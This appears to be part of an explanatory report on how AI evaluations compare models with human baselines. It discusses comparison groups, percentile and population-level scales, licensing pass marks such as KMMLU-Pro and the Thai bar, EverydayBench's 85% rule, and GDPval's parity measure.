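The machine and the people should also have the same tools and the same form of questions, or the report should say how they differ. On the bar exam, Katz and colleagues split each essay question into parts and gave GPT-4 one part at a time, lightly reworded, because this produced more detailed answers. Human candidates get the whole question at once. The instructions given to the machine also affect its score. Martínez found that GPT-4's multiple-choice score was at the 48th percentile of people who had passed when the prompt simply asked for an answer, and at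 the 82nd when it included worked examples and more detailed instructions.

A human average needs a margin of error. If the 198 Diamond questions are a sample of the questions that could have been asked, an expert score of 70% is uncertain by about six points either way, even before allowing for differences between experts. o1's three-point lead over that score was therefore weak evidence that it outperformed experts. These uncertainties do not cast doubt on today's 25-point lead.

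Developers can avoid some of this work by using a contest that people already enter. Epoch AI gives the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. The contestants were motivated, the time limit was fixed and the judges drew on decades of marking practice. But the people who enter the contest then become the comparison group. The Olympiad is for school students, so a result there compares a model with the best of them, not with professional mathematicians.

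### Choosing people to suit the purpose

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Newly licensed practitioners are the natural choice for deciding whether a system may start supervised work, because licensing bodies make the same decision about people. As with any cut score, the relevant members of this group are those who only just passed.

A machine's results against newcomers can't support a claim that it matches their seniors. A 2024 review, *Evaluating the competency of ChatGPT in MRCP Part 1*, found that GPT-4 had passed nine of eleven British postgraduate medical exams, including every exam open to doctors with no more than a year of clinical experience. GPT-4 failed one in radiology, which requires two years, and one in orthopaedic surgery, which requires six. Lack of experience may not be the reason, since both specialties also depend heavily on images. Even so, the claim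 that GPT-4 "passes doctors' exams" was true for junior doctors but not for these two more senior groups.

Average practitioners are the right comparison for an employer or health service considering handing existing work to a machine, because their work is what clients get now. OpenAI's GDPval makes this kind of comparison. A system slightly better than average would improve the service overall if its mistakes were no more serious than people's. But it would still be worse than a large share of practitioners, and a client who switched to it from one of the best would get worse service.

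Comparison with top specialists is useful for work beyond ordinary competence, such as referrals and original research. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons also uses this comparison, because the concern is that a model could give an attacker skills that only a handful of people have. A system can be very useful without meeting this standard. Those that meet it have usually done so in one topic, and the claim should name that topic because human accuracy falls quickly outside a specialty.

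Teams are the right comparison for work that no one person does. Several hospital departments work together on a puzzling patient, and Google's threshold for automated AI research refers to teams for the same reason. A team baseline has to state the team's size, time and cost, since almost any score is possible with enough people and time. It is the most expensive of these baselines to collect, and a team is much harder to recruit than a single physician with a textbook.

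Sometimes, though, a single physician is the right comparison. In a rural clinic with one generalist and no specialist within three hours' drive, the physicians who got 36% with books and the internet fairly represent the care a patient with a rare disease would otherwise get. For that clinic, the comparison with generalists is the relevant one, provided the results hold up with real patients. A teaching hospital with every specialty would learn much less from the same 83%.

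## Scales that place machines within the human population

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that Huang gave no definition, test or threshold. To make such claims testable, researchers have proposed scales that show where a system falls within a whole population, rather than only whether it is above or below one group.

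### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind's first proposal, defines five levels of performance, mostly by percentiles.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
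| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can receive a level for one task, or a general rating if it reaches that level on most mental tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at writing short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks.

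The percentiles are norm-referenced, so they depend on who counts as skilled. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would include every adult who is literate and fluent in the language. The right comparison group is less clear for the bar exam, where GPT-4's score would make it Expert among February candidates, Competent among July candidates and only Emerging among people who passed. The restriction to skilled people is also easy to forget. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people are not skilled at drawing.

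If "skilled" means fully qualified, the levels become demanding. On the invented benchmark where experts average 65 with a standard deviation of 10, a system would need to score 65 to be Competent and about 78 to be Expert, both above the equal-groups cut score of 50. By definition, nine in ten qualified people would fall short of DeepMind's Expert level, however well trained they were.

Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks should count towards a general rating. They also didn't say what share of the tasks a system must pass, except that it would be very high and probably below 100%.

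### Percentiles of educated adults

DeepMind's second proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on how to measure people. It divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

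Evaluators would give a system several tasks of varied format and difficulty for each faculty. They would keep the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent body would check the tasks and results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, each showing what share of the sample the system outperformed.

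Burnell and colleagues illustrate this kind of scale with three imaginary systems. The first is below the human median on some of the ten faculties and would probably struggle with some real work. The second is above the median on all ten. The third outperforms nearly everyone on all ten, though they say this result would need further scrutiny because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

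They published no profile of a real system, and many of the tests didn't exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

A profile would also have to specify which system was tested. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole product, including its built-in tools, instead of the model alone. The software around a model can change its score considerably. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

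Changing the population from skilled adults to educated adults makes the percentiles less useful for claims about experts. Suppose one educated adult in 2,000 can plan the synthesis of a new compound without supervision. In a group of 2,000, the top 1% is 20 people, and only one of them is an expert chemist. A system could reach the 99th percentile in chemistry by beating 1,980 people who never studied it beyond school.

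### A checklist for a well-educated adult

The Center for AI Safety, which helped build Humanity's Last Exam, also led the work on *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives a weight of 10% to each of ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities.

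GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Each score is the share of points earned on a weighted checklist, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57% of adults. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. It got no points for storing new long-term memories because it couldn't retain what it learned between sessions.

The total depends heavily on the weights. If the first three abilities counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that a single total can hide a severe weakness. A system that scored 90% could still have no long-term memory, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

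A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient at everything on the list, whether or not they have a degree. Calculus is worth two points, so a well-educated adult who has forgotten it could lose both and fall short of the definition. A borderline well-educated adult might score much lower. People can also score a system themselves using the published descriptions, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these scores may differ.

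In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no current model has an official score on the checklist.

### Levels based on the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, start from individual test questions and use everyone alive as the reference population. If *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer a question correctly, the question's level is:

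L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the logarithm, which sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, a question that everybody can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2. The logarithm spreads out the top of the scale, so success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 are two levels apart, even though the corresponding percentiles, 99.9 and 99.999, look almost the same. With about eight billion people in the world, a question that only one person can answer is at level 9.9, and a question nobody can answer has no finite level.

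The method combines two measurements. One rates what a question demands, using 18 rubrics from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Each rubric describes an ability, a field of knowledge or another source of difficulty, with examples for levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rates each question on all 18. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

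Evaluators can use the same rubrics to profile an AI system by measuring how its success falls as the demands rise. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure, because the task requires more of the second ability than the system has. Neither the system's profile nor the task's depends on how other AI systems perform, so a new model doesn't change the scores of old ones.

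The other measurement is *p*, which nobody has observed for the whole world. Romero and colleagues began with five sets of questions that people had already answered and used only those that need no pictures.

| Source | People who answered | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, a mathematics and science test | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Mainly young adults and students online | 25 |
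| UK Biobank | 168,415 people from a British health study that recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

They then gave a language model the question, the correct answer, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and asked what percentage of the world's population would succeed. They told the model to allow for age, schooling, health and forgetting after leaving school. For example, one PISA question asks for a man's walking speed, given the length of his steps, and 19% of the students got it right. If those students represented the world's population, the question would be at level 0.72. If the model estimated that only 8% of the world's population would succeed, the level would rise to 1.1.

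Romero and colleagues acknowledge that using everyone alive as the reference population has some odd results. Because that population includes babies and people with dementia, "human level" may be easier for a machine to reach than it would be against healthy, educated adults. The same skill can also have different levels in different populations. Suppose one educated adult in 1,000 has a skill, nobody else does, and educated adults make up 40% of the world's population. The skill's level is then 3.0 among educated adults and 3.4 worldwide.

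### Checking the estimates

Using language models to build a scale for measuring language models invites an obvious objection. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, answer it for demand ratings. They say that the rating model applies a rubric written by human experts, and that earlier research has found that models can apply such rubrics much as experts do. This answer doesn't cover the estimates of *p*, for which a model has to accurately predict how well people in Indonesia or Morocco would do on a question.

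Romero and colleagues tested this skill on samples whose overall success rate they knew. They gave five models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or pupils in one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for the whole sample. The table compares the models' estimates with a baseline that uses the subgroup's rate unchanged.

| Source | Models' average error | Error with no adjustment | Models' correlation with true rates | Correlation with no adjustment |
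|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 points | Not reported | 0.76–0.83 | Not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models removed a third to a half of the error. On TIMSS, only two of the five had a smaller error than no adjustment, and all five ranked the questions less accurately. The comparison is rough because the figures with no adjustment are averages across groups, but it gives little reason to trust the models with school tests from many countries.

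The average for TIMSS also combines two groups of countries with very different results. In a group that includes the US, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In another, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the models were practically unable to predict which questions pupils would find harder. Romero and colleagues argue that the method fails predictably, as cultural distance from the models' training data increases. That would help researchers decide when to distrust it, but most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries where it worked best.

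The test was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample whose success rate the model had to estimate. There is no true worldwide figure to check estimates against, and the models disagree. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's worldwide estimates differed from the reference figures by an average of 17 percentage points, and Grok 3's by 34, so the two models' estimates must have been at least about 17 points apart on average. Estimates of 20% and 3% would place the same question at levels 0.7 and 1.5 respectively.

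### A different base for each ability

Zhou and colleagues had assumed as a rule of thumb that success becomes ten times rarer with each rubric level. To test this, Romero and colleagues grouped the questions by their highest demand and calculated the average base-10 level at each rubric level. They then fitted a straight line to the averages. If moving up one rubric level divides the success rate by B, it adds log₁₀(B) to the base-10 level, so the slope *m* of the line gives the base:

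B = 10^m

For knowledge, the slope was 0.71, which gives a base of about 5.1. Some of the formulas add half a level to every question to place it in the middle of a band, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

| Demand | Calibrated base | How many times rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes a competent person) | 32 | 1,000,000 |
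| Attention and scanning | 17 | 87,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 100 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 3.0 | 80 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 9 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 |

With a base of 10 throughout, every figure in the last column would be 10,000. Under the calibration, level 3 corresponds to about one person in 130 for knowledge but one in four for comprehension, so if a system is at level 3 on both, its knowledge is much rarer among people than its comprehension. A chart of the levels would not show this difference, because both scores would be at the same height.

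The finding that the bases differ is more reliable than their exact values. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for atypicality explains only 12% of the variation between them. For understanding other minds, the slope was negative, meaning that questions rated more demanding came out as easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4. All the bases also depend on the models' estimates of worldwide success.

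Prunty and colleagues use a similar scale without this calibration. They wrote their levels guided by intuition about how many people could meet each demand, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5. The levels therefore don't correspond to precise shares of the population, but the researchers avoided having to estimate shares that nobody has measured.

### Few people at the top

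Experts are at the top of any scale of the whole population, where there are the fewest people to test. Suppose ten people in a representative sample of 1,000 outperform a system. The system is at the 99th percentile of the sample, but its true percentile could be anywhere from about 98.2 to 99.5. If one adult in 2,000 is an expert chemist, the sample has a 61% chance of containing none.

A requirement that a system beat everyone tested becomes harder to meet as more people are tested, because the best of 10,000 people is usually better than the best of 100. To be 95% confident that fewer than one person in 10,000 could outperform a system, evaluators would need to test about 30,000 people and find nobody who did.

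Estimating success rates with a model doesn't solve this problem either. The lowest average error in Romero and colleagues' checks was about three percentage points. An error of that size matters little when the true rate is near 50%, since estimating 53% instead of 50% changes the level only from 0.30 to 0.28. But if the true rate is 1% and the model estimates 4%, the level drops from 2.0 to 1.4. Placing a question at level 4 requires accuracy to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

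Without a correction for guessing, a four-option question can't have a level above 0.6, because a quarter of people would get it right by chance. A GPQA question that only one person in 10,000 could work out would then get the same level as one that nobody could.

Evaluators could test experts separately and weight the results by how common experts are. If 60% of chemists can answer an open-ended question, one person in 2,000 is a chemist, and nobody else can answer it, *p* is 0.03% and the level is 3.5. But if one non-chemist in 1,000 can also answer it, the level falls to 2.9. Evaluators would therefore still need a large sample of non-experts to find the few who can answer.

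### Rare abilities and adequate ones

Even an exact percentile wouldn't show whether a system is good enough. A score of 26 on the dosage test would be six answers short of safe practice, even if it beat 99% of adults. Conversely, the hummingbird question from Humanity's Last Exam would have a very high level, though a good ecologist doesn't need to know the answer.

Romero and colleagues reply that they use the population only to fix the units. The average human foot could serve as a unit for measuring tables without implying anything about how long a table should be. In the same way, once the scale exists, researchers can place AI systems, groups of people and tasks on it. The rubrics also describe what each level demands, so a level can mean more than how few people reach it. This is a good defence of the scale as a measuring instrument, but researchers still have to find out what level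 an AI system should reach.

To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees how important each of 18 mental abilities was to their work. The answers show where a system's strengths match a job's priorities. But the researchers say this match doesn't test whether the system meets the job's demands, and they recommend using it to choose candidates for a trial.

Giving a system a single position on the scale also assumes that tasks get harder for machines in roughly the same order as they do for people. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that people's and models' errors are correlated on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. But Zhou and colleagues observe that models can solve very hard university mathematics and fail at basic arithmetic. If a system passes most questions at level 4 and fails many at level 1, neither level describes it well. A human scale can't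 by itself establish whether a test works the same way for people and machines, a property called measurement invariance.

### Putting a cut score on the scale

A normed scale would still help with expert-level claims. It would make clear which population a system is being compared with, and it could make scores on benchmarks that few people have taken comparable to scores on well-studied tests. It would also show in which subjects a system is far above most people and in which it is not, which an average across subjects hides.

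Such a scale could make standard setting easier by supplying the order of difficulty that the Bookmark method needs. If its levels were accurate, a panel of chemists could start from them, remove questions that a chemist doesn't need to answer, and place their bookmarks.

Suppose the chemists required a two-thirds chance of success and the last question before the median bookmark was at level 3.2. A developer could then say that a system answers at least two thirds of questions at that level correctly, that about one person in 1,600 can answer such a question, and that the panel expects this performance from a chemist who has just begun to work alone. The figure of one in 1,600 would come from the population data, but only the chemists could judge that level 3.2 was enough.

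## Licensing pass marks, authors' thresholds and parity with professionals

Convening a panel of chemists is slow and expensive, and AI evaluators rarely do it. Those who want to call a system good enough usually use the pass mark of a licensing exam, choose a threshold themselves, or check whether graders like the system's work as much as a professional's.

### Fourteen Korean licences

A licensing pass mark is appealing because an authority outside the AI industry set it for people, before anyone knew how a model would score. Hong, Kim and colleagues used such marks in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (2025) for KMMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the exams for 14 Korean professions, including law, accountancy, pharmacy and medicine. For each profession they report whether a model passes, as well as its percentage of correct answers.

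Most of the licences require at least 40% in every subject and an average of at least 60%. Judicial scriveners, whose work resembles a paralegal's or a notary's, need at least 40% in every subject but no particular average. The bar exam is norm-referenced, so a certain proportion of candidates pass, ranked from the top, and the cut-off is usually about 900 points out of 1,660. Hong and colleagues converted this to a fixed pass mark of 54.22%.

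The subject minimums revealed weaknesses that an average alone would have hidden. Three models (o3-mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 4 Maverick) scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam but failed because they fell below the minimum in law.

The minimums also help explain why the model with the most correct answers did not pass the most exams. OpenAI's o1 got 78.1% right overall and passed 10 of the 14, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, got 77.7% right and passed 12. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that balance across subjects matters. Luck matters too. One of the exams that Claude passed and o1 failed was the bar, where Claude answered 84 of the 150 questions correctly and needed 82. (These are old models now, so the scores are of historical interest only.)

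Official pass marks don't always come from standard-setting studies. The same 40% and 60% rules apply to pharmacists and patent attorneys, however hard the year's questions are. Glass complained about this practice. Korea's radiological technologists also need 60%, well below the 71% that an Angoff panel arrived at.

### What a borrowed pass mark loses

KMMLU-Pro doesn't include the full exams. Its developers turned pictures into text where they could and dropped the remaining picture questions, questions with more than one accepted answer, and the later exam stages, which require written answers for many of the licences. The physicians' part has 150 questions, fewer than half of the 320 in the version of the Korean medical exam on which researchers tried the Hofstee method.

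A pass mark belongs to a particular set of questions. Suppose that judges rated the 40 questions of the pharmacists' dosage test by the Angoff method. They gave 0.85 to each of 30 text questions and 0.65 to each of 10 questions that require reading a chart, so the cut score is:

30 × 0.85 + 10 × 0.65 = 25.5 + 6.5 = 32

Suppose judges expect a borderline pharmacist to answer 32 of an exam's 40 questions correctly, which sets the pass mark at 80%. If a developer drops the 10 chart questions and keeps the 80% rule, a model needs 24 of the remaining 30. But the judges expected the borderline pharmacist to get 25.5 of those, or 85%, so a model with 25 correct answers would pass despite falling short of the judges' standard. If the chart questions had been easier than the rest, the 80% rule would have been too strict instead. Without ratings or candidates' results for each question, nobody can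 tell whether dropping questions has made an exam easier or harder to pass.

Describing a picture in words can also do part of the candidate's work. Finding a shadow on an X-ray is harder than reading that there is a shadow in the lower left lung.

Minimum scores for each subject are less reliable when the subject has fewer questions. Someone who answers half of a subject's questions correctly on average will score below 40% about 8% of the time if the subject has 40 questions, and about 17% of the time if only 10 are left.

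Leaving out the later stages matters more, because a candidate who passes the multiple-choice stage of a two-stage exam has only earned the right to sit the second stage. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the omission, but in their results table they describe the passing scores as showing that a model obtains the licence.

Licensing bodies also restrict who may sit the exam. KMMLU-Redux, a companion benchmark, draws on exams for Korean technical qualifications that require either a bachelor's degree or at least nine years of experience. These exams can leave out much of what eligible candidates have already shown they can do, so a pass means less for a candidate without that background.

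Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose an exam passes 95% of competent candidates and 30% of incompetent ones.

| | Trained candidates | Untrained candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, out of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Competent and pass | 76 | 19 |
| Incompetent and pass | 6 | 24 |
| Share of those passing who are competent | 93% | 44% |

The same result means less when fewer of the candidates are competent, as on the invented benchmark with few experts. A model's training resembles neither group's, so we can't use a licensing board's experience with its usual candidates to judge which column is closer.

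### Three essays from the Thai bar exam

A study of the Thai bar exam avoided several of these problems by using new essay questions and real examiners. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners write one question each on partnership and company law. Eight models and 42 people preparing for the bar answered all three. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets the people used and didn't tell the examiners that any candidates were machines.

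Each answer was worth ten points, and the pass mark was 15 out of 30. Fifteen of the 42 people (36%) passed. According to the study's text, two of the eight models (25%) passed, but its table of scores has three at or above the mark: Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 20 each, and GPT-5.4 Pro with 16. Three passes would make the models' rate 37.5%, so the study's suggestion that models may pass less often than people appears to depend on a counting error.

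The real exam has four sessions of ten questions each, and candidates need roughly half marks in a session. A three-question test with the same proportional pass mark is much less reliable. A candidate who averages 6 out of 10 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points from one question to the next, would fail a ten-question session about 10% of the time and a three-question one about 24% of the time. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 2, 7 and 7 and passed by one point, so a different first question could easily have changed its total by more than that margin.

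The pass mark also means little unless we know who marked the answers. All three examiners marked 15 of the answers and roughly agreed on most of them. But three answers to the second question reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The examiners gave one of these 1, 7 and 8 points. The grading rules allow 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing.

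On these three answers, the strict examiner's marks were four to six points below those of the examiner who marked the second question for everybody. Six points is enough to turn a total of 20 into a fail. The official pass mark would still be 15, but reaching it would take a quite different level of legal reasoning.

Replacing the examiners with AI graders would produce more agreement without showing which examiners were right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models mark the same answers. On the disputed ones, 22 models gave marks close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. A benchmark graded by these models would in effect have a more lenient standard than one graded by the strict examiner, and the models' close agreement would make that standard look well founded.

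### The 85% rule in EverydayBench

Most AI benchmarks are not based on a licensing exam, so their developers set their own thresholds. For example, *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EverydayBench, a benchmark of 77 everyday online tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip. Each task has several components, and a grading model scores each component from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the system partly did what the component requires, and 5 means it did so fully and satisfactorily. To pass a task, a system needs a weighted average of at least 85% and no component score below 3.

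An average of 85% corresponds to 4.25 out of 5. If a task has four equally weighted components and an agent scores 4 on each, its average is 80% and its work does not count as satisfactory. One more point on any component would raise the average to exactly 85%, which is enough to pass.

Huang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing results at other thresholds. The table shows their results for 19 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and for three of those combinations separately.

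| Average needed to pass | All 19 combinations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 54% | 86% | 62% | 55% |
| 80% | 44% | 75% | 47% | 44% |
| **85%** | **32%** | **55%** | **30%** | **32%** |
| 90% | 18% | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| 95% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 5% |

Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first place under the official rule, passes 66 of the 77 tasks at a threshold of 75%, 42 at 85% and 9 at 95%. Depending on the threshold, the same work could support a headline that agents usually succeed or that they nearly always fail.

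The ranking changes much less with the threshold. Its correlation with the official ranking is at least 0.94 at thresholds between 75% and 90%, and falls to 0.87 at 95%. Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 is first, or tied for first, at every threshold. Closely matched models do change places. For example, GPT-6 Luna is ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna at 75%, behind it at 85% and ahead again at 90%. EverydayBench is therefore a reasonable guide to which agent is better, even for readers who disagree with the 85% rule, but its finding that agents complete only about a third of tasks satisfactorily depends heavily on that rule.

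The minimum of 3 for each component has little effect. Removing it would let only five more of the 1,463 runs pass, whereas the Korean subject minimums failed models that had scored over 85%. The effect is small partly because, with four equally weighted components and a required average of 85%, a system that gets 2 on one component has to get 5 on all the others, so very few runs can meet the required average but miss the minimum.

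Neither part of the rule accounts for how serious a shortcoming is. In one task, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to holidaymakers, and asks for a quick look at the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allow short-term rentals of a whole home. If they don't, the plan fails however good the market is. An answer to a request like this with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 3 would average 90% and pass, even if the 3 was for missing a fact that should stop the purchase.

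Huang and colleagues state a performance standard in words, which is that the work should meet the stated requirements, be usable for its purpose and support its important claims. They also tested the grading model against two people, who agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. But this test covered the scores of individual components, not where to draw the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory work. To find that line, they could ask people to read answers that scored between 75% and 95%, without seeing the scores, and say which they would use, much as judges do in the body-of-work method.

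### How GDPval compares work

GDPval, the benchmark behind OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.2, has graders compare a model's work with a professional's and sets no threshold. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. The occupations chosen from each sector are those that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and 220 of these, five per occupation, were used for the published comparisons.

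The professionals needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Fewer than one applicant in ten was selected to write tasks. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and might require a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a legal memo.

A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks the work samples without being told who produced them. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The researchers collected three attempts per task from each model and had three people grade each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. The graders could sometimes guess which sample came from a machine, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

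Comparison suits this kind of work well. A legal memo has no answer key, and two good ones may look quite different. Both pieces answer the same request, so a hard task is hard for both sides. Differences in severity, which cause so much trouble on an Angoff panel, largely cancel out, since a grader who thinks poorly of both pieces can still say which is better. The method also has no ceiling, because the researchers could replace the human work with that of a stronger model if the current ones began to win every time. (Such a result would no longer say anything about professionals, though.)

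The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, with a tie against a win or a loss counting as half an agreement. As on L2-Bench, some of this agreement is due to chance. If a model won 40% of its comparisons, tied 10% and lost 50%, random verdicts in those proportions would agree 51% of the time, and 71% would be about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the usual corrections for chance apply less directly because their verdicts are ordered, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, has a version for ordered scores.

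In the first results, published in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. It was particularly good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5, which came second, was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who cares mainly about correct figures might therefore have preferred GPT-5. OpenAI reported the 70.9% for GPT-5.2 later the same year.

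Both of these figures count ties in the model's favour. Epoch AI, which republishes results from the public GDPval leaderboard, shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. If a model's work is exactly as good as the professionals' and a fifth of comparisons are ties, the model wins 40% and loses 40%. It then scores 40% on wins alone and 60% on wins plus ties. A score of 50% marks parity only if each tie counts as half a win.

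The total is also weak evidence about any one occupation. If no task ended in a tie, a model at exact parity would win at least four of the five tasks in about eight of the 44 occupations by luck alone.

### Winning half the comparisons

Parity means that the model's work is about as good as the professionals'. It doesn't establish whether either is good enough, because one piece can be better than the other even when neither is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their cost estimates ignore the possibility that the professional's work is also undesirable.

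Parity can also be too strict a standard, as an expert average can be too strict a cut score. The professionals who took part were experienced and carefully chosen, so someone who had only just qualified would probably lose to most of them.

GDPval provides some direct evidence of how much parity with professionals can differ from adequacy. The researchers took work by GPT-5 that had been judged worse than a professional's and asked other graders how bad it was.

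| Verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | 3% |
| Bad and unfit for use | 26% |
| Acceptable, but worse than the professional's | 48% |
| Better than the professional's after all | 23% |

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If 29% of the losing work was unusable and everything that won or tied was usable, then at most about 18% of all its work was unusable. GPT-5 was therefore well short of parity, yet perhaps 82% of its work was acceptable. Whether that is enough depends on the job and on how often the professionals' own work was acceptable, which the graders weren't asked.

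The difference matters for OpenAI's estimate of how much time a model saves. In one scenario, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

Here *H* is the time the professional needs to do the task (404 minutes on average), *M* is the model's time (about 4.5 minutes), *R* is the review time (109 minutes) and *w* is the model's win rate. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, professionals work 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. But this assumes that they redo every piece that doesn't beat a professional's, including the acceptable ones. If they redid only the unusable 18%, they would work about 2.2 times as fast.

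Rare disasters have the opposite effect, because a win rate counts a catastrophic loss the same as a narrow one. From the table, up to about 2% of GPT-5's work was catastrophic. If each such piece slipped past the reviewer and cost a firm $50,000, a 2% rate would add $1,000 to the average cost of a task, compared with $361 for the professional's time. Two models that each won 60% of their comparisons would get the same main score on GDPval, even if one lost only on style and the other occasionally recommended fraud.

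### Asking whether the work is acceptable

Graders could supply most of the missing information by also judging whether a competent professional could send each piece to the client as it is, with separate judgments for the model's work and the professional's. This would take little extra time, because graders have already spent an hour or more reading both.

In the next table, which is invented, a model wins exactly half of its comparisons in two occupations.

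| Verdicts on 100 tasks | First occupation | Second occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces acceptable | 85 | 30 |
| Only the model's acceptable | 5 | 20 |
| Only the professional's acceptable | 5 | 20 |
| Neither acceptable | 5 | 30 |
| **Model's work acceptable** | **90%** | **50%** |
| **Model's win rate** | **50%** | **50%** |

An employer in the first occupation might let the model do the work with light supervision. In the second, half of the model's output is unusable, and it is at parity only because the professionals do no better. Their results could be this poor because the tasks were badly explained, or because this kind of work normally needs a second draft.

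The added question would bring back the problem that comparison avoids, which is that some graders are stricter than others. Graders would need a description of borderline work and practice on examples. Somebody would also have to decide what share of the work must be acceptable, and a hospital would presumably choose a different figure from an advertising agency.

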